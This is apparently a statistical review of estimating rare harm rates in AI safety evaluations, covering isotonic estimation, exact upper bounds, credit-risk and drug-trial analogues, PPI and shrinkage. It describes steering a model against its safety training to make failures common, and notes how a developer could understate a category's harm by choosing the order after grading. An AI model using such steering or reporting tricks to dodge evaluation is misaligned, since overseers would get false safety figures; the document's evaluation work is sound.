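| 2 | 17 | 4.2 | 72% | 2.52 | 1.34 |

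The restriction stops helping at the break-even gap of 0.84 standard errors, where the criterion rejects the order in only 28% of samples. Collecting more data shrinks the break-even gap in percentage points but leaves the 28% rejection rate unchanged. The adaptive estimator's error peaks at about 1.35 times that of the direct estimates, for reversals just under two standard errors. When a reversal is small enough that imposing the order does not increase error, the adaptive estimator is less accurate than always imposing it.

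Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, found the same weakness when estimating the effect of newspapers on voter turnout. They compared a precise estimate that might be biased with a noisier, unbiased one. An estimator that switched to the noisier estimate only when the two differed significantly had a mean squared error up to 75% higher than the noisier estimate alone. The error was largest when the bias was moderate, because it was large enough to matter but often too small to trigger the switch.

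They recommend soft thresholding, which ignores small differences between the two estimates but moves gradually towards the noisier one as the difference grows. In their example, its error never exceeded the noisier estimate's by more than about 39%. Their theory covers a single estimate rather than a table of pooled ones, so these figures won't apply exactly to harm rates.

### What a favourable score is worth in a small evaluation

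Small categories gain the most from an order restriction, but their data also provide the weakest test of whether the order is true. In the simulation with 200 units, the criterion accepted the true order in 94% of samples and the false one in 88%. An evaluator who considered an order equally likely to be true or false should therefore be only 52% confident in it after the criterion accepts it. That figure would be 71% with 2,000 units from the same population, and 96% with 8,000 units from a population of 40,000.

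The order in that simulation was only slightly wrong, but larger reversals can also go undetected in small samples. In another simulation by Oliva and colleagues, with five categories and about 40 units in each, the criterion rejected the false order in 36% of samples when the reversal was equivalent to 9 percentage points. At 13.5 points, it did so in 60% of samples, and the order-restricted estimates had 30% more error than the direct ones.

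Survey examples have the same limitation. Liao and Meyer suggest that the criterion can provide evidence that an order is valid. In their yes/no cholesterol data, with about ten people per category, the order-restricted estimates scored 0.32 and the direct ones 1.28. The lower score is a reason to use the order-restricted estimates, but it is weak evidence on whether the share with high cholesterol rises at every step.

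Oliva and colleagues applied the criterion to LDL cholesterol in a sample of 1,637 adults, assuming that it rises across ten age groups. The direct estimates violated this order in the three oldest groups, but the criterion favoured the order-restricted estimates, by 18.9 to 23.4. LDL cholesterol may really fall at those ages, perhaps because more people take cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the score doesn't rule this out.

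*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI helps people cause harm, recommends a stricter standard for null results than finding no significant difference. It asks researchers to run equivalence tests, which show that an effect lies within limits set in advance. For an order restriction, the evaluator would have to show that any true reversal is smaller than the break-even gap.

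With two equal categories, small samples can meet this standard only when the restriction leaves the estimates unchanged. The upper 95% confidence limit for the reversal falls below 0.84 standard errors only if the direct estimates are already in the assumed order by at least 0.8 standard errors. When the restriction does change the estimates, the same data can't show that the change is safe, so support for the order has to come from elsewhere.

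An evaluator can also compare the two sets of estimates on held-out responses, as debiased cross-validation does, but a small category has few responses to hold out.

### When average error hides a dangerous category

In a small evaluation, imposing a false order may still reduce the average error, and the simulation with 200 units supports this. That is a good reason not to worry much about detecting a false order if the purpose is to minimise average error across a large table. In a safety evaluation, however, a serious mistake about one category can outweigh small improvements in the others.

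Oliva and colleagues observe that their estimator tends to correct large spikes in the direct estimates, which usually come from very small samples. This is useful in a table of salaries, but in a safety evaluation a spike may be the problem that the evaluator is looking for.

Suppose an evaluator assumes that harm rates never fall from tier 1 to tier 6, and every response has the same chance of selection.

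| Tier | Harmful / graded | Direct estimate | Order-restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 25 | 20.0% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 6 / 200 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3 / 25 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 3 / 25 | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 2 / 25 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 2 / 25 | 8.0% | 10.0% |

Tier 1 was supposed to be the safest, but a fifth of its graded responses were harmful. Pooling it with tier 2 gives both tiers a rate of 4.9%, so a reader who sees only the last column has no sign of a problem. The Wilson interval is about 2.7% to 8.5% for the pooled rate and 8.9% to 39% for tier 1 alone, so the two don't overlap.

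Chance is an unlikely explanation. If tier 1's true rate were 4.9%, the probability of five or more harmful responses in 25 would be about 0.7%. Even this figure favors the assumed order, because tier 1's five harmful responses helped raise the pooled rate to 4.9%.

For tiers 1 and 2 alone, the criterion rejects the order, with scores of 16.8 for the direct estimates and 32.4 for the order-restricted ones. With all six tiers it favours the order, with scores of 33.7 for the direct estimates and 29.2 for the order-restricted ones, because pooling tiers 3 to 6 reduces the complexity term enough to outweigh the misfit in tier 1. Adding these four unremarkable tiers also keeps the Wald test from detecting the spike, raising its p-value from 0.014 to 0.17.

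A simulation by Oliva and colleagues suggests that a wrong order can often go undetected. They used 20 categories with about 40 units each and lowered the mean of the last category by the equivalent of 13.5 percentage points. The criterion rejected the order in 16% of samples and the Wald test in 47%. Keeping the order, as the criterion usually did, made the average error 38% lower than that of the direct estimates. But applying the restriction to the underlying means would pool the last eight categories and overstate the last one by the equivalent of more than 11 points. If instead the category assumed to be safest had a higher rate than the order implies, the restriction would understate its rate by the same amount.

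An evaluator should therefore check each category against its pool as well as calculating an overall score. A binomial calculation like the one for tier 1 is enough. Some categories will look unusual by chance, and a Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tiers the threshold falls from 5% to 0.83%, and tier 1's p-value of 0.7% is still significant. With 14 categories the threshold falls to 0.36%, and the same result would not be significant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommends reporting p-values with and without them.

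### Penalising reversals instead of forbidding them

A softer restriction would keep part of the spike visible. Nearly-isotonic regression, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2011, allows the estimates to break the assumed order but adds a penalty for each reversal. With sample sizes as weights, the estimates minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_{d=1}^{D} n_d(\hat\theta_d-t_d)^2+\lambda\sum_{d=1}^{D-1}\max(t_d-t_{d+1},\,0).$$

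The method gives the direct estimates when $\lambda$ is zero and the usual order-restricted estimates when $\lambda$ is large enough. In between, it reduces reversals without always removing them, which for two categories is a form of soft thresholding. In the example, $\lambda=1$ gives rates of 16% for tier 1 and 3.5% for tier 2, and any value above about 3.8 pools the two tiers completely.

*Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (Minami, 2019) shows that ordinary isotonic regression can be much less accurate than the raw data when the true values break the order badly. In its simulations, nearly-isotonic regression performed about as well as an ideal method that knew where the breaks were. But the paper concerns long sequences, such as GPS readings that rise steadily and then drop suddenly. The best results also depend on a well-chosen penalty weight $\lambda$, and a table of six or 14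 harm rates gives an evaluator little information for choosing it.

### Safeguards in reporting

The simplest safeguard is to publish the direct estimates beside the order-restricted ones, along with the number of graded and harmful responses in each category and which categories were pooled together. The csurvey package can plot both sets of estimates with their confidence intervals. Readers can then see how much the assumed order changed each estimate, and use the direct estimates if they doubt that order.

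Evaluators should also fix the order before grading. Someone who chooses it afterwards can make it match the direct estimates, so that it passes every check without having been tested. A developer worried about one category could also lower its reported harm rate by ranking it safest after seeing the grades, because the restriction can never raise the estimate for the category ranked safest.

Medicine has rules against this kind of choice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares today's AI safety evaluations to early drug approvals, when a lack of observed side effects in small trials was taken as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to requirements for pre-registered trials large enough to detect the effects that matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes run a secure pre-registration service, with independent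 review of the methods before data collection.

For an order restriction, the registered plan should state the order and the reasons for it, the weights, the constant in the criterion, the threshold for checking each category, and what happens if a check fails. An evaluator more worried about missing a dangerous category than about losing precision could choose a constant below 2. With $C=1$, the criterion for two equal categories rejects the order at the break-even gap in 44% of samples instead of 28%, but it also rejects a tie in 16% instead of 8%.

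When a category contradicts the order by a wide margin, the evaluator should report that as a finding and investigate it. In the example, someone should read tier 1's five harmful responses to see whether the grader misjudged them or the conversations belong in another tier. If neither explains the result, the evaluator can grade a new random sample from tier 1. Out of 100 new responses, about 5 would be harmful if the true rate is 4.9%, and about 20 if it is 20%. If the evaluator accepts the higher rate when 11 or more are harmful and the lower rate otherwise, the conclusion will be wrong about 1% of the time or less, whichever of the two rates is true.

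The evaluator should estimate Tier 1's harm rate from the new sample alone. Tier 1 attracted attention because its first result was unusually high, so including those 25 responses would probably overstate the rate.

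## Upper bounds for very rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a category's graded sample contains none. For example, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If every category's direct estimate is zero, the estimates already satisfy any order restriction, so the least-squares estimator leaves them unchanged. An order restriction can still lower each category's upper bound, which is the highest rate that is plausible given the data.

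### Samples with zero or one harmful response

If none of 30 sampled responses is harmful, the usual standard error is zero, so the textbook 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. But if the true rate is 3%, the real standard error is 3.1 percentage points, and 40% of samples of 30 contain no harmful responses. The interval misses the true rate in all of those samples, so its coverage can't exceed 60%.

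One harmful response in 30 gives a positive standard error, but the normal approximation is still poor. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is 8.7%, while the exact binomial bound is 14.9%. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) call the coverage of the textbook interval, which uses this approximation, "chaotic".

For a clean sample, meaning one with no harmful responses, the exact bound has a simple formula. If the true rate is $\theta$, the probability that $n$ independent random responses are all harmless is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

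$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a sample contains no harmful responses, the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the rate at which such a clean sample would occur 5% of the time. This bound is about 0.11% for 2,800 responses and 9.5% for 30. The one-sided Wilson bound for 30 responses is 8.3%, which is slightly too low, since a true rate of 9% would produce a clean sample 5.9% of the time.

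### How an order lowers the bounds

Suppose an evaluator finds no harm in three categories with 30, 100 and 300 graded responses, and assumes that $\theta_1\le\theta_2\le\theta_3$.

| Category | Clean responses | Separate 95% bound | Responses used with the order | 95% bound with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 430 | 0.69% |
| 2 | 100 | 2.95% | 400 | 0.75% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.99% | 300 | 0.99% |

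To prove the bound for category 1, suppose its true rate is $p$. The order implies that the other two rates are at least $p$, so the probability that all 430 responses are harmless is

$$(1-\theta_1)^{30}(1-\theta_2)^{100}(1-\theta_3)^{300}\le(1-p)^{430}.$$

If $p$ is above 0.69%, the right-hand side is below 5%. The same argument works for category 2 with the 400 responses from categories 2 and 3. Category 1's responses can't help bound category 2's rate, because category 1's rate might be far lower.

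The three bounds also hold jointly with 95% confidence. If any of them is false, the chance that all 430 responses would be clean is less than 5%. An evaluator who publishes the bounds only after such a result therefore has less than a 5% chance of publishing a false one.

The order lowers a category's bound only if the categories ranked above it have clean responses. If the sample sizes were reversed, with 300 responses in category 1 and 30 in category 3, the bounds would be 0.69%, 2.28% and 9.5%. The order would not lower the bound for category 3, which has the highest assumed rate. The reversed sample sizes are more likely in a random sample of traffic ranked by user vulnerability.

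The method also works when the sample contains some harmful responses. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) proves that an exact binomial upper bound calculated from a run of ordered categories is valid for the lowest category in the run. The other categories' rates are at least as high, so including them can only make harmful responses more likely and the bound more conservative.

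The evaluator must choose the run of categories before seeing the results. Suppose category 3 had 5 harmful responses in 300 and the others had none. Category 1's upper bound would be about 2.4% using all three categories and 2.3% using only categories 1 and 2. Picking the lower of the two figures raises the chance of error, because the result is wrong if either figure is too low. Dimitriadis and colleagues allow for every possible run, and for both lower and upper bounds, by dividing the permitted error by the number of bounds. Three categories have 12 bounds, and this correction raises category 1's upper bound in the clean example from 0.69% to 1.27%.

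### The cost of a false order

Suppose category 1's true rate is 5% and the other two categories are harmless. A sample of 30 from category 1 will contain no harmful responses about 21% of the time, and the evaluator will then report a bound of 0.69%, about a seventh of the true rate. The separate bound of 9.5% would have been correct.

The bound is little better when the sample includes harmful responses. Three harmful responses in category 1 make 3 in 430 overall, which gives a bound of 1.8%. The bound reaches 5% only with 14 harmful responses, and 30 draws at a rate of 5% almost never produce that many. A bound with a stated confidence of 95% therefore falls below the true rate nearly every time.

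Harmful responses can show that the assumed order is wrong. With 3 harmful responses in 30, the exact 95% lower bound for category 1 is 2.8%. But under the assumed order, the 400 clean responses in categories 2 and 3 imply that category 1's rate is at most 0.75%. Dimitriadis and colleagues use such contradictions to reject an order. With their correction for all possible runs, three harmful responses in category 1 would not be enough to reject this order, but four would.

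When no category's sample contains a harmful response, every lower bound on the harm rates is zero, so the results give no evidence against an assumed order, even if it is wrong.

An evaluator who doubts the order can weaken it by assuming only that category 1's rate is at most $c$ times the rate of either other category. The bound then solves

$$(1-\theta)^{30}\left(1-\frac{\theta}{c}\right)^{400}=0.05,$$

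which gives roughly $3/(30+400/c)$. Category 1's bound is 1.3% if its rate could be twice the others', 2.7% if it could be five times as high, and 4.2% if it could be ten times as high. Publishing these figures beside the 0.69% would show readers how much of the apparent safety comes from the assumption.

### Credit ratings with few defaults

Banks must estimate the probability that a borrower in each rating grade will default, but a good grade can go years without a default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, propose "most prudent estimation", which uses the same bounds as the example above. They assume the rating grades rank borrowers correctly. Grade A's default probability then can't exceed grade C's, so its highest possible value occurs when all the grades are equally risky. They estimate this highest value for grade A from the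 borrowers in all three grades, for B from those in B and C, and for C from its own borrowers only.

The method needs little change when some borrowers default. The estimate for each grade becomes the exact upper bound calculated from all the defaults in that grade and the riskier ones. Pluto and Tasche give an example with and without defaults:

| Grade | Borrowers | 95% bound, no defaults | Defaults in second case | 95% bound, second case |
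|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.37% | 0 | 0.97% |
| B | 400 | 0.43% | 2 | 1.10% |
| C | 300 | 0.99% | 1 | 1.57% |

Three defaults in other grades more than double the bound for grade A, although none of its own borrowers defaulted.

The method gives prudent bounds only if the ranking is right. Without the ranking, 100 borrowers and no defaults would give grade A an upper bound of 2.95%, eight times the 0.37% in the table.

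Practitioners have nevertheless criticised the method mainly for being too cautious. Grigutis (2023) notes in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* that this has led to adjusted versions. In the example with three defaults, the overall default rate is 0.375%, but even the 50% bounds exceed it for every grade, at 0.46%, 0.52% and 0.56%. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the estimates down to match either the overall default rate or, more cautiously, an upper bound for it.

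Another criticism is that the bank has to choose the confidence level. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, shows that with one default among 1,000 borrowers, the estimate is 0.17% at 50% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.47% at 95%. Tasche proposes a Bayesian estimate that avoids this choice. He also notes that the original method can give nearly identical estimates to different grades, because it separates them largely by how many borrowers they contain. Banks still seem to use the original method widely, perhaps partly because the UK regulator required estimates based on upper confidence bounds.

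The bounds can also come out in the wrong order. If grade B had two defaults and grade C none, the 50% bound would be about 0.38% for B and 0.23% for C. Pluto and Tasche suggest adding imaginary defaults to grade C until its bound exceeds B's, provided the bank has made sure the ranking is correct. They do not say how many defaults in a supposedly safer grade should count as evidence that the ranking is wrong.

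A recession can make many borrowers default at once, so 300 borrowers who all repay in a good year are weaker evidence of a low default rate than 300 independent cases. Pluto and Tasche model this by assuming a 12% correlation between the values of borrowers' assets. With no defaults, this raises the 95% upper bound for grade C from 0.99% to 2.78%. Graded responses in an AI evaluation can also share causes, for example if many prompts use the same template or come from the same user. A bound that treats those responses as independent will then be too low.

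Banks can compensate by using more years of data. After five years without a default, and with the same correlation within each year, grade C's bound falls to 0.37%. AI evaluators have less chance to do this, because developers often replace a model within months and the old model's clean record doesn't establish the new one's harm rate.

### Toxicity in early drug trials

Phase I cancer trials test increasing doses of a drug on very small groups of patients to find the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) simulates such trials with groups of three and an average of at most six patients per available dose. At the end of each trial, isotonic regression weighted by the number of patients makes the estimated toxicity rates rise with dose. The recommended dose is the one whose estimate is closest to a target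 of 25% or 30%, excluding any dose whose estimate is more than 5 percentage points above the target.

Suppose serious side effects occur in 0 of 3 patients at dose 1, 1 of 3 at dose 2, 1 of 6 at dose 3 and 2 of 3 at dose 4. The observed rate falls from dose 2 to dose 3, so the estimator pools them at 2 in 9, or 22%. Both doses are then equally close to a target of 25%. Yuan's rule picks the higher dose when the shared estimate is at or below the target and the lower dose when it is above. A revised tie-breaking rule was the main reason the share of trials ending in a correct decision rose by about 10 percentage points.

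The assumed order was true in every simulation, but the trained policies and the conventional designs still reached the correct decision in only about 60% of simulated trials. The errors therefore came from small samples and from how the trials allocated patients to doses. The simulations don't show what would happen if toxicity fell at higher doses.

Toxicity usually rises with dose, but not always. Some antibodies that activate the immune system can cause a severe reaction when treatment begins, so doctors start with small doses and increase them. A schedule that ends at a high dose can then be safer than one that starts at a moderate dose, and ranking the schedules by their final dose would get the order wrong. In trials that combine two drugs, it is often unclear whether more of one and less of the other will be safer, so the order is only partial. There is even less reason to assume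 that a drug's benefits rise with dose, because they may level off or decline.

Researchers who expect toxicity to rise steadily may also object to giving two doses the same estimate. In *Centered Isotonic Regression*, Oron and Flournoy (2017) assign a pooled estimate to the average of the doses involved and draw straight lines between the resulting points. In simulations with smooth curves, this roughly halved the mean squared error wherever the estimates differed from those of ordinary isotonic regression. With staircase-shaped curves it increased the error, more than doubling it in the largest samples. The method needs a numerical distance between doses, which severity tiers for prompts don't have.

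### Exact intervals for ordered rates

In 1988, Max Morris developed small-sample confidence intervals for ordered yes/no data and proved that they contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level. As Oron and Flournoy describe the method, the upper bounds start with an exact binomial bound for the highest dose and move down one dose at a time, using each bound to tighten the next. Lower bounds start at the lowest dose and move up. The original formula contains a mistake, and Oron documents a correction that Morris approved in *Analytical confidence intervals using the Morris (1988) algorithm*.

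Oron and Flournoy tested 90% intervals at five doses. They also tried a combined version that uses the Wilson interval wherever it is narrower. The table gives the average coverage.

| Subjects per dose | Morris, smooth curves | Combined, smooth curves | Morris, staircase curves | Combined, staircase curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| 16 | 98% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

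The Morris intervals were safe but wide, averaging 52 percentage points with four subjects per dose and smooth curves. This was no narrower than Wilson intervals, which ignore the order. The combined intervals averaged 47 points. These figures are averages over doses with widely varying response rates, so they give little information about coverage for harms with true rates near 1%.

Kim, Fay and Proschan (2018), in *Valid and Approximately Valid Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data*, found a similar trade-off in data where researchers check each subject once to see whether an event, such as a hepatitis A infection, has already happened. Their exact intervals guarantee the stated coverage but are too wide in small samples. Shorter approximate intervals usually worked well but had poor coverage where the true rate rose steeply. When an upper bound is meant to support a claim of safety,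 guaranteed coverage matters more than a shorter interval.

### What justifies the order in each field

In the hepatitis study, the order follows almost directly from the definition of the outcome. If antibodies last for life and the risk of infection is stable over time, the share of people who have ever been infected can't fall with age. In drug trials, the order relies on biology, since each dose contains more of the same substance than the one below it. Credit analysts design rating grades to predict default, the outcome the bounds describe, and can check their methods on other portfolios with many defaults.

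Severity tiers for prompts have weaker support, since the refusal rates described earlier show that worse harms are not necessarily more frequent. Tiers of user vulnerability are more closely related to the outcome, but most of the evidence for them comes from the Claude.ai study. The order can also change between versions of a model, because developers can train a new version against one kind of harm but not another.

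Some orders in AI evaluation hold by definition. The chance that a model gives at least one harmful response in ten attempts at a prompt is never lower than the chance in five. If an evaluator tests separate random samples of prompts from the same population with five and ten attempts, they can share information between the results as safely as with the infection data. However, such an order doesn't rank one category of prompts against another.

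### Making rare failures common enough to count

An order restriction uses clean responses from other categories to tighten a category's bound. Targeted sampling instead produces more failures on the same prompts, then corrects the estimate for the increase. Establishing an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 by ordinary sampling takes about 300,000 clean responses. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rates that low from about 1,000 graded responses and a set of ungraded ones that are easy to produce.

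Their main example is a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that they trained to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, which can leak information through the time it takes to run. It typically has no failures in 2,000 attempts.

To make failures common, Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of the safety training. Let $p_M$ be the original model's probability for the next token (a word or part of one) and $p_N$ the trained model's. They sample from a new distribution:

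$$\log p_\alpha=\log p_M+\alpha(\log p_M-\log p_N)-\log Z_\alpha,$$

where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the trained model and $\alpha=0$ the original. Positive values push the model further from its safety training. At $\alpha=4.5$, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%.

The method then estimates the rate at lower values of $\alpha$ in two ways. The first uses the token probabilities of the 124 failures to measure how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, then extends that trend in a straight line back to the trained model. The second weights each failure by its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the altered one, on the same principle as the survey weights that correct for oversampling flagged conversations.

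In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that the researchers found by direct sampling. That is impressive for such rare events, but an error that large could still change whether a model is judged to meet a safety limit. The straight-line estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the measured range. The weighted estimate can be far too low if the trained model fails in ways that the altered model rarely does.

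Targeted sampling of this kind also requires the full token probabilities of both models, which developers and auditors of open-weight models have but most outside evaluators don't, whereas an order restriction requires only graded responses. But an evaluator with those probabilities could use targeted sampling in each category separately, without assuming which category has the higher rate.

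## Other ways to share information between categories, tested on AI evaluations

An order restriction improves a category's estimate by using graded responses from other categories. An evaluator can also use easily obtained predictions for the ungraded responses, or pull each category's estimate towards a value predicted from all the categories. Researchers have tested both methods on AI evaluations.

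### Prediction-powered inference

Human grading is expensive, but a language model can judge every response in a category for very little. Its verdicts alone would give a biased harm rate if it is too strict or too lenient. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates that bias from the responses that people also graded. If $f_k$ is the judge's prediction of the human grade for response $k$, the estimate is

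$$\hat\theta_d^{\,PPI}=\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{k\in U_d} f_k+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{k\in s_d}\frac{y_k-f_k}{\pi_k}.$$

The first term is the judge's average over the whole category, and the second corrects for the judge's average error.

Suppose the judge flags 80 of a category's 1,000 responses (8%). People grade a random 50 and find 4 harmful (8%), but the judge flags 6 of the same 50 (12%). The judge's rate in the sample is 4 percentage points higher than the human rate, so PPI lowers the judge's overall figure from 8% to 4%. The sample contains a larger share of flagged responses than the whole category, so the direct estimate of 8% from the human grades is probably too high.

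Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have had this formula since the 1970s. The formula still gives a direct estimate, because it uses human grades only from the category being estimated.

A poor judge can make PPI less precise than the human grades alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the human grades. For a yes/no judge that flags about as many responses as are really harmful, that means a correlation below 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem with a tuning weight $\lambda$:

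$$\hat\theta_d^{\,\lambda}=\hat\theta_d^{\,HT}+\lambda\left\{\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{k\in U_d} f_k-\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{k\in s_d}\frac{f_k}{\pi_k}\right\}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda=1$ gives plain PPI. In the example, $\lambda=0.5$ gives 6%. The best $\lambda$ is the covariance between grades and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. With this value and simple random sampling, the variance of the estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the direct estimate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between grades and predictions. Arawjo advises using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and considers a judge with $\rho^2$ below 0.2 too poor to use.

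That standard is harder to meet when harms are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. At a harm rate of 10%, $\rho^2$ is 0.72, so tuned PPI cuts the variance by 72%. At a harm rate of 1%, more than two thirds of the responses the judge flags are harmless, so $\rho^2$ falls to 0.27 and plain PPI would double the variance.

PPI also has trouble when a category's sample contains no harmful responses. If the evaluator estimates $\lambda$ from that category alone, $\lambda$ is zero because the grades don't vary, and the estimated harm rate stays at 0%. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the estimate can be negative. For example, if the judge flags 3% of the category but 6% of the sample, PPI gives a harm rate of −3%.

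### Learning a judge's errors from other categories

PPI can also share information between categories by learning how the judge errs. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, studied whether chatbots answer election questions differently when told the user's race or party. They made 72 comparisons, each with 186 pairs of answers. For 40 pairs in each comparison, they had people rate how similar the two answers were.

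For each comparison, they used the other 71 to learn how the judge's scores relate to human ratings, then corrected any remaining error with the comparison's own ratings. This assumes that the judge errs in similar ways across comparisons, but not that the comparisons have similar averages. If the assumption fails, the intervals get wider but remain valid in large samples.

The method gave narrower intervals than plain PPI on the human ratings. However, Emmenegger and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling the judge's scores can't improve on tuned PPI in large samples, so any gain over tuned PPI must come from a curved relationship between scores and ratings. In a test where one model's scores stood in for the human ratings, choosing $\lambda$ from a few dozen labels made the intervals too short. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 improved coverage and barely changed the error.

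They fitted the curve with isotonic regression, which here assumes that higher judge scores go with higher human ratings. This assumption does not rank the comparisons.

### Fay–Herriot shrinkage

The Fay–Herriot model, which dates from 1979, shares information about the rates themselves. It treats each category's true rate as a shared prediction plus a random departure:

$$\theta_d=x_d^{\top}\beta+v_d,\qquad v_d\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

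Here $x_d$ describes the category, for example by the judge's average score, and the coefficients $\beta$ are the same for every category. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far true rates typically lie from their predictions. If the direct estimate has sampling variance $V_d$, the model's estimate is

$$\hat\theta_d^{\,FH}=a_d\,\hat\theta_d+(1-a_d)\,x_d^{\top}\beta,\qquad a_d=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+V_d}.$$

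The weight $a_d$ on the category's own data is close to 1 when the direct estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is noisy. Suppose a category has a direct estimate of 16% and a shared prediction of 10%, and $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points. With 25 graded responses, the standard error is about 6 points, so the weight is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, and the combined estimate is 11.2%. With 400 responses, the standard error is 1.5 points, the weight is 0.8, and the combined estimate is 14.8%.

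Shrinkage assumes that the categories' harm rates resemble a shared prediction, and it estimates from the data how similar the rates are. An order restriction assumes only a ranking of the categories. It requires less knowledge of how large the differences are, but unlike shrinkage, it requires the evaluator to get their direction right.

The earlier six-tier example, in which the supposedly safest tier had 5 harmful responses in 25, shows the difference. The table adds Fay–Herriot estimates that use the overall harm rate of 6.5% as the shared prediction and assume $\sigma$ is 3 points.

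| Tier | Graded responses | Direct estimate | Order-restricted | Fay–Herriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20.0% | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 and 4 | 25 each | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 and 6 | 25 each | 8.0% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Shrinkage halves the estimate for tier 1 but leaves it the highest in the table, so a reader can still see that something is odd. But if harm rates do rise from tier to tier, shrinkage towards a single average lowers the estimates for the top tiers, which an order restriction would not do.

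The guarantees also differ. *Dominance properties of constrained Bayes and empirical Bayes estimators* (2013) notes that Fay–Herriot estimates improve on direct ones when there are at least three categories. That improvement is in the error combined across categories, so the estimate for an unusual category can get worse. If the true rates follow the assumed simple order, then by Lee's theorem the order-restricted estimates have a smaller error than direct ones in every category, given normal errors and suitable weights.

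### A benchmark with 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues combined the two approaches in September 2026. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, calculates a tuned PPI estimate for each category and then applies a Fay–Herriot model to those estimates. An extended version, taxonomy smoothing, also uses a hierarchy of categories, so that each estimate borrows more information from closely related categories than from distant ones.

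They tested the methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public benchmark collection, where they could check every estimate against the full results. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 task types from five benchmarks, with about 27 labels per task type. They drew 100 samples and tried three kinds of extra information about each question. The first two were the answers of an earlier maths specialist model and those of an earlier small generalist model. The third was the question's historical difficulty, meaning the share of earlier models that got it right.

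The table gives the root mean squared error, where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy.

| Estimator | Maths specialist | Generalist | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (Horvitz–Thompson) | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Plain PPI | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Fay–Herriot on direct estimates | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
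| With taxonomy smoothing | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

The best method reduced the error from 0.082 to 0.059. Doubling the number of labels reduced the direct estimate's error slightly more, to 0.056. Coverage of the 95% intervals was between 0.93 and 0.95 for every estimator.

Without extra information, shrinking the direct estimates towards a single average with the Fay–Herriot model reduced the error only from 0.082 to 0.080. This was probably because accuracy varied so much between task types that the average was a poor estimate for any one of them. Harm rates can vary just as widely, as they did in the study by Li and colleagues.

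Two models can also be equally informative about individual questions but not about whole categories. The specialist's and the generalist's answers correlated about equally with phi-4's (0.31 and 0.33), but the generalist's average score on each task type predicted phi-4's much better. The specialist did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading. An evaluator choosing between two equally accurate safety judges could face the same problem if one is inconsistent across categories.

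These results are for accuracy, which is rarely close to 0% or 100%. When all the sampled labels in a task type agreed, the estimated variance was zero, and the researchers left that task type out of the comparison for that sample. This excluded an average of 0.6 of the 34 task types. At a harm rate of 3%, a sample of 27 would contain no harmful responses 44% of the time, so the same rule would exclude almost half the categories.

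The standard formula does not improve the estimates for those clean categories, where an evaluator most needs help. Their estimated variance is zero, so the weight $a_d$ equals 1 and the estimate remains 0%. An evaluator can instead calculate the variance from a smoothed rate or model the counts of harmful responses directly, as some survey models do.

### Satisfaction in chat traffic

The second test used PRISM, the dataset of user-rated chatbot responses. Kawano and colleagues treated its 68,371 ratings as the traffic of one service and divided them into 63 categories, one for each combination of 21 models and three conversation types. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per category.

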